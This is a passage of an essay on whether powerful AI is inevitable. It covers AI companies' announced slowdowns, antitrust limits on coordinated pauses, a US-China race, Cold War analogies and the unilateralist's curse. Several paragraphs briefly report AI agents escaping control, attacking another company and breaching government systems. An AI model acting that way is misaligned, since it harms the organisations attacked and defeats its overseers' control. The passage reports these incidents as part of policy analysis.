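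Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Holland & Knight, he argued for acting now because AI was speeding up AI research faster than safety work could follow, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that existing safeguards weren't good enough. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's; coordination on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries; and eventually coordination with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step that doesn't require competitors to agree.

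Altman replied in a post that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). Musk wrote that Dario was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded in support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella later said he favoured a slowdown too, but WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* notes that these leaders don't agree on how to achieve one. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

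In his second essay, published on 30 November along with news of the pretraining delay, Amodei outlined a law that would include limits on pace. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

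Only the first of those reasons involves competition, so the other two would still apply if Anthropic had no rivals. In January 2026 Amodei had said he would favour a pause if every competitor joined in, and it is hard to tell whether he has changed his mind or meant only a short pause. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. The answer matters to the inevitability claim because if a developer would build powerful AI even without a race, competition isn't the reason it does so, and an agreement among rivals would not by itself change what that developer wants.

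Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that Amodei said in 2025 there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". But he told CBS News that the probability is very low if developers build AI in the right way and very high if they build it in the wrong way (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Someone who thinks that has a reason to stay near the front of AI development despite the danger, to try to control how AI gets built.

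### Are the pauses real?

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not how it is using its chips. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that a false one would probably provoke a whistleblower. An employee could expose an outright lie, but it would be much harder to expose a company that described an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice, because only a few managers would know the original schedule.

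Embedded evaluators could help verify a pause, and they have already seen more than the public has. Anthropic let METR researchers review internal data and interview staff. But Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access each promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who can't see the training schedule and compute use can't confirm that a company has paused.

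METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Even with six weeks lost to the delay, a year at that pace would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old one. A company can therefore announce a real delay and still be moving much faster than it was before anyone talked about slowing down. The comparison is rough, because the estimate covers only some kinds of task and Anthropic continued its other research during the delay.

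The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors either. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. Other news may have moved the price, and investors might have thought a more secure model would sell better. But if they had expected the delay to make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, the shares would more likely have dropped.

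Smaller companies suspect that a general slowdown would benefit the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, thinks his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones. He told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate". Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals might have to close or sell themselves to the leaders.

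Whether they are right depends on the kind of slowdown. If every company had to stop where it was, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If capability were capped at a level that rose as safety research progressed, the leaders would wait at the cap while others caught up. A delay by one leader also helps its competitors, at least for a while. If the frontier stood still for six weeks while the institute kept up its pace, the institute's gap would shrink by nearly a quarter. So the objection is strong against a freeze that the leaders design for themselves, but weak against Anthropic's own delay.

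A company can benefit from a policy and still sincerely believe in it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But OpenAI was refusing to release a model it could have sold, which suggests that its concern was sincere. Their suspicion is still a good reason for governments not to let the companies write the terms of a slowdown alone.

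### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to slow down therefore doesn't break it. If several companies slow down after talking to each other, a court has to decide whether they agreed to do so and, if they did, which of two tests to use. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing and agreements between competitors simply to limit output, without considering any benefits. For most other agreements they apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

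The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might see an agreement to develop AI more slowly as a limit on output. If so, a safety justification would be unlikely to make the agreement lawful. A court would see a plan to fund safety research jointly very differently if each company remained free to set its own timetable. Congress has given joint research ventures partial legal protection.

Antitrust precedents make it harder for AI companies to defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe structures, but the court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to defend an agreement by saying that competition itself is harmful. Earlier, in 1969, the government sued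 American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Their agreement held back a technology that would have made cars cleaner, whereas a slowdown in AI is meant to prevent harm, but the case shows why officials are wary when rivals agree to innovate less.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and a court order. They have no leaked emails, and their complaint treats the essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in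 public, and confirmed in public". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July statement.

The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew of the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

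The companies can reply that agreeing in public that something is a good idea isn't the same as agreeing to do it. Courts don't treat similar behaviour by rivals as illegal without evidence of an agreement. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety rather than slowing development. SpaceXAI and Google also kept releasing models, which makes the plaintiffs' case harder to argue.

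In mid-November the suit was still a proposed class action, which means the court had not yet decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent other subscribers. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move the dispute into private arbitration, and that the plaintiffs opposed this. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate it.

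American officials have shown little enthusiasm for exempting AI companies from antitrust law. The companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, called the request "moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes other current and former officials who think existing law leaves enough room for safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Companies can also ask the department in advance whether it would object to a plan.

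Antitrust law gives companies much clearer room to share information about dangers than to agree on speed. In 2014 the two U.S. antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's article, this guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. As described, it wouldn't cover agreements on pace either. One question in a debate that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published in November was whether an agreement to slow down should count as ordinary safety cooperation at all. European law is no more permissive, since it expressly prohibits agreements to limit technical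 development, though it exempts some that bring wider benefits.

Antitrust law therefore makes it legally risky for rivals to agree that each will slow down if the others do, which is what players in a coordination game need to do. But any company may slow down by itself, and a government may order all of them to. The plaintiffs accept individual slowdowns and don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly said that firms should pause unsafe products until they know how to control them.

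The companies also face legal pressure to stop developing new models. On 12 November a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying them. The nonprofits argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. If either request succeeded, the defendants would have to stop whether or not their rivals had agreed to, so they would no longer face the antitrust problem.

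### Giving up a lead

A company that stops after an accident may be acting in its own interest. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash loses money, but it could lose far more by flying them. OpenAI's pauses seem partly self-interested in the same way. Its agents had attacked another company and probed government websites, and another escape could have led to lawsuits, new laws or worse. The pauses show that companies will sometimes stop despite competition. But they came only after something had gone wrong in public, and a catastrophe from powerful AI might not begin with a small accident that leaves time to react.

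Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because the company says that no incident or credible suspicion of one caused it. Anthropic also acted without the large lead that its February policy had made a condition for pausing. Even so, it may not have risked much, because OpenAI, its closest rival, had paused training and shelved a model a few weeks earlier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic was giving up, and that Chinese companies were falling behind.

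The clearest case of an AI company giving up a lead is Anthropic's decision not to release the first version of its chatbot, Claude, which it trained in 2022 and used for safety research instead. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became the fastest-growing consumer product up to that time. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between it and what the public could already use had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to be first in an enormous market, but it delayed the arrival of such chatbots by months at most, because OpenAI was ready to release one.

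None of the companies has yet stayed paused for safety while a rival overtook it. Anthropic may soon face that choice. Amodei says the company will extend its delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, and by then OpenAI may have started training again.

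## Are the United States and China in a race they cannot leave?

The first reason Amodei gave for not wanting to stop AI development was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. American politicians say much the same about China. This worry is harder to answer than worries about rival companies, because a government can order every company on its own territory to slow down, but not companies in other countries.

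### The American case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who expected arms control to be unstable, made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AI systems might be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might produce ten years of progress in one. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with technology perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. If progress became ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage as the coalition had.

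Aschenbrenner feared that China would take the lead by stealing American companies' methods and weights, then building power stations and data centres faster than the United States could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to make its systems safe. With a lead of a year, a country can spend six months on safety and still finish first, which it can't do with a lead of two months. He thought a large lead would also let the United States persuade China to accept an international safety regime.

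This is a better argument than a simple fear of losing, and it fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan would work only if Chinese leaders waited while the United States built something that could disarm them, and then accepted American terms. American leaders would also have to want to spend their lead on safety, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

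In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, said that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Most of its proposals concerned data centres, electricity, lighter regulation and selling American AI to allies, although it also called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems. A country could win a race for markets and infrastructure without being the first to build powerful AI.

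When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump answered that whoever wins AI wins. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

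Trump's position is less fixed than these remarks suggest. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) reports that Trump told a Fox News correspondent after the same summit that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. His aims are also hard to read because his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots. When he promises to win at it, he may not mean building a system far beyond the best human minds.

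### What China's government is pursuing

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are for how widely people use AI, not how capable the best system is. In April, Xi had told the Communist Party's leadership that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and that China should become self-reliant in chips and basic software.

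China is spending heavily on AI, but its spending doesn't look like an attempt to build powerful AI first at any cost. A national AI investment fund launched in early 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Bank of America estimated that China's total capital spending on AI in 2025 could reach $98 billion, more than half of it from government. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, promised 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years, while Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025. Researchers at RAND who surveyed Chinese policy that year found government support at every level of the industry, from chips and electricity to laboratories and applications.

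Some Chinese companies talk more like American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and only the first step towards superintelligence. Alibaba sells the computing power needed to build such systems, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict them, as some American executives do.

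The distinction between the state and the companies isn't entirely clear. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", a translation of a Chinese phrase that can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. Researchers at Georgetown University argued in 2025 that Americans have overlooked a different route to AGI, a large project in Wuhan that puts AI systems to work throughout the city so that they learn from the real world. China may therefore be pursuing general AI without copying the American method of building ever larger language models.

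Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not visibly racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American companies and officials. Rendall's two co-authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so they already had a position on the question. China could also be hiding such an effort, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. But a secret effort would need huge numbers of advanced chips, and Chinese developers have complained for years that they can't get enough of them. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was.

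Chinese companies' goals may matter as much as the government's to the claim that powerful AI is inevitable, because Alibaba or DeepSeek could build it without any state plan. Chinese leaders could probably stop them, though. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest listing in history. An American president who tried something similar would soon face a legal challenge.

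Beijing appears to have military ambitions for AI, even though it isn't visibly racing to build superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi talks mostly about sharing AI. In July 2026 he described its development as a "symphony of international cooperation" and urged countries to use open-source AI, The Daily Jagran reports. Openness also serves China's interests, because the country that is behind gains most from it, and a government that adopts a Chinese open-weight model doesn't depend on an American company.

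### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines many tests into one score and measures how long it takes a Chinese model to match a score that an American model has reached. Trump's claim of at least a year is near the top of that range, though the gap may have changed since Epoch made its estimate.

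The comparison covers only released models. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back strong models in 2026, so the gap between the systems inside the laboratories could be larger. It could also be smaller if Chinese companies have stronger models that they haven't released. A seven-month lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If American models now improve in seven months as much as they once did in fourteen, the same lag leaves China twice as far behind.

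The gap in chips is much wider. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the administration's policy, but few specialists dispute that China is far behind in making advanced chips. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier by getting more out of each chip and by using American chips that they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. They also learn from American research and the outputs of American models.

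Such a gap could make a race more or less likely, depending on what each side concludes from it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. In the models of races, competitors are more tempted to take risks when the contest is close. A gap of several years might persuade Chinese leaders that they had nothing to gain by racing and give American leaders time to be careful, but a gap of seven months is less likely to do either.

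### What chip controls do

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. It has loosened and tightened these controls several times. The best American chip that Chinese companies can now buy is Nvidia's H200, which requires a licence and is not Nvidia's newest. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build a supply of their own.

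On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump told Fox News that Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips might go on sale in China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

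A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers, so the controls probably widen the gap in the short run. They also give Chinese leaders a strong reason to fund a domestic chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the United States will have lost its main source of pressure. Critics say DeepSeek's success shows that the controls have failed, and supporters reply that China might have caught up by now without them. China's lag alone doesn't settle the argument, because nobody can observe how large it would be without the controls.

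The controls could also help or hinder an agreement. They let the United States offer to sell China more chips in return for limits on how China uses them, and they preserve a lead that the United States could use to go slower. But Chinese officials would see an American proposal to cap AI as another attempt to keep China behind. If both countries stopped where they are, China would stay seven months back, and smaller companies object to an industry freeze for the same reason. And the more chips China makes for itself, the harder they are for outsiders to count.

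Rendall and colleagues take the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing. If the US government believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, it would be unlikely to sell good chips to its closest competitor. At least some of the time, Trump seems to treat AI as an industry in which America should make money.

### When defence looks like attack

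A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, so that the other responds and both end up worse off, even if neither wants a war. Missile defence is the usual example. A state that builds a shield against missiles sees it as plainly defensive, but a rival sees it as preparation for a first strike, because the shield would then need to stop only the few missiles that survived the attack.

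The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. AI clearly meets the first condition. A model that finds software flaws is as useful for breaking into a rival's systems as for repairing its owner's. Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attackers overall, but some fear it could help states design new biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines.

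American policy in autumn 2026 illustrates the problem. Frudd reports that Bessent said AI attacks were coming from Chinese models and that America's best protection was for its own laboratories to stay ahead. He may well have meant it defensively, but a Chinese general would take it to mean that America intends to keep the most powerful cyber weapons permanently. On 30 September, less than a week after the two presidents had agreed to talk about AI risks, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. If China responds by building more military AI, Hegseth can cite that as proof that the command was needed.

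Rivals can ease a security dilemma by counting each other's weapons, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win. Rendall and colleagues also report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every measure a country might take to protect its nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government could still wrongly fear for its weapons and fire them early in a crisis.

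The idea of a security dilemma can be used to excuse too much, because it applies only when both states want to be safe. If one wants to dominate the other, the other is right to be afraid, and offering reassurance would be a mistake. American officials suspect that China wants to dominate, and Chinese officials can find the word "dominance" in the US AI Action Plan.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

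Americans have twice raced against a rival that turned out to be much further behind than they feared, and both times they kept going after they found out.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis persuaded the American government that Germany might turn the discovery into a bomb, and the Manhattan Project grew to employ about 130,000 people. But German officials concluded in 1942 that they couldn't build a bomb in time to affect the war. They left their scientists a modest research programme that never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around that time, because there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two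 months after Germany surrendered.

This is strong evidence that fear of a rival can start a project, and that the project can continue after the fear has gone. By 1944 the Americans kept going because they were still at war with Japan, saw the Soviet Union as a future rival, and wanted their $2 billion project to succeed. The case is much weaker evidence that the fear was foolish. In 1940 Germany had excellent physicists and a supply of uranium, so trusting Hitler not to try to build a bomb would have risked losing the war. The case is a reason to keep checking what a rival is doing, and to decide in advance what to do if the rival turns out to be doing little.

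The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a mistaken belief that the United States was, or soon would be, behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. After the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American intelligence estimated that they could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that America had fallen behind. In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have built so many if it had known what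 the Soviets were planning.

The parallel with AI is fairly close. Politicians and companies gained from the fear of Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union's own boasts added to it, and good information came too late to prevent the American build-up. But rivals do sometimes catch up. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, partly because the American build-up had alarmed it.

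Two cases of overestimating a rival are a biased sample, because governments have underestimated rivals too. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Western governments also failed to see the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme for well over a decade. History shows that governments are bad at this kind of estimate and seldom undo what they did because of a wrong one, but not that China must be further behind than Americans think.

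Americans in 2026 are better placed in one respect than they were in 1957, because they can download and test China's best open-weight models. The Chinese can also learn a lot by using American models. But neither country can easily see what the other is running in its laboratories, and no tool yet reveals AI systems the way spy satellites revealed missiles.

### Talking about it

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI. They promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, to hold another exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that one calls the subject "super intelligence" and the other "AI". China's official list of outcomes,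 Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places the dialogue seventh of eight.

Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent said in November that the new dialogue was meant to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither man said the dialogue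 was meant to slow AI development.

The incident channel could help if the governments work out the details. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an obvious reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This is realistic, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Australia says that one of them breached a government health data portal. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which were bad enough to pass on. Without such a channel, if a runaway American agent disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, it might look like a deliberate attack.

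Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Someone would have to decide which actions are "major" and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds counts as taking part. Each country would also find it very hard to check that the other was complying.

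Even a detailed version would restrict only how armies use AI, not the power of the AI that companies build. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that in the competition itself "we must stay ahead". McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade was much easier to make progress on than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build trust. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

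### What racing would risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would endanger the United States even if it had a good chance of winning. The United States might still lose, and the race might lead to war. Armies in a hurry would hand more decisions to machines, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory, so a race would add to the reasons for fighting over it. A rival might also attack before it lost its nuclear deterrent, a danger that Katzke and Futerman stress.

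The argument that AI could lead to war is the most speculative part of the paper, which contains several objections to it. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't start a war to prevent it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over what looks like ordinary commercial research. Spies might also steal any breakthrough before it gave its owner much advantage. Rendall and colleagues reply that a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself very fast.

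Loss of control can happen without anyone choosing war. A country in a hurry has less time for safety research. It also keeps more of its work secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes and for the two countries' researchers to help each other. The protein study somewhat supports the claim that hurried competitors do less careful work, although the biologists were competing for credit rather than national survival.

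A race could concentrate power too, even if the more democratic country won it. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship last forever, and Rendall and colleagues think his fear was reasonable. But like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home.

### If one side stops alone

Defenders of racing can accept all of this and still oppose stopping. They argue that if the United States stopped and China didn't, powerful AI would be built anyway, and the most important decisions about it would fall to a one-party state that censors its citizens and might take less care.

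The size of the gap gives a rough idea of how long the leading country could hold back before losing its lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries have been advancing equally fast. If it stopped and China carried on, China would draw level in seven months. If it only halved its speed, China would take fourteen. With a lead of four months, those figures would be four and eight. The United States therefore has time for some caution without any agreement, but not for years of it, unless China also slows when it has no leader to follow.

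It isn't clear whether China would be less careful. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, failing grades for safety, but no American company scored higher than a C+. Chinese law requires companies to pass a government security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, though this mostly covers political content. The best-documented loss of control so far happened at an American company. The argument about freedom is stronger, because a Chinese lead would matter a great deal to anyone who doesn't want the Communist Party's methods of government to spread, no matter how carefully China's engineers worked.

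The reply also assumes that China would keep going, but Beijing's plans and spending give only limited support for that. Chinese leaders might continue because the technology is profitable, speed up because they saw a chance to win, or be relieved. American talk of a race makes the first two reactions more likely, as Rendall and colleagues warn, because a government that repeatedly hears that its rival intends to dominate the world has to prepare in case that is true.

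Either country could do some useful things without trusting the other. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share research on keeping AI under control in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But many safety methods would also make a rival's AI more useful, and a government determined to stay ahead might keep those to itself.

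The danger of stopping alone is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone for long, but it doesn't justify going as fast as possible or refusing to stop if China would stop too. No American president is known to have asked whether China would stop.

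## If the leaders held back, would someone else build it?

Even if the United States and China both stopped, a smaller company or another government might carry on. This version of the inevitability claim could hold without a race between the leaders, as long as one builder was able and willing to continue. Reconciling the main rivals therefore wouldn't be enough to refute it.

### The most optimistic judge decides

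In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who thinks best of the action decides for everybody.

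In their model, each person estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 per cent in a group of four, 58 per cent in a group of five and 97 per cent in a group of twenty. A larger group's average estimate tends to be more accurate, but the action happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to rise as the group grows.

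Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, whereas AI developers expect to profit and usually think their own system would be safer than a rival's. Those able to build powerful AI are also probably more optimistic about it than experts in general, because someone who thinks it is too dangerous to build is less likely to start a company to build it. Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that some people can't take an action only because they once judged it a bad idea and never acquired the means.

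People can correct for the unilateralist's curse if they know about it. Someone who finds that nobody else favours an action has reason to suspect their own judgement is mistaken. In one version of the model, four people who can't communicate do best if each acts only when they estimate the action's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. They could also vote and abide by the result even if they disagree with it. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore argues against treating the curse as a problem for all agents. But these remedies work only on people who want what is best for everyone, and a single developer that ignores the vote can still build powerful AI.

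Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that history doesn't support discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is much weaker when nobody can reverse a mistake.

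The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, the member most pessimistic about it decides whether it passes. If five governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the treaty has a 41 per cent chance of failing. A ban on powerful AI that required every capable government to join could fail because one refused to sign, or because one signed and built the AI anyway.

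### At least one builder

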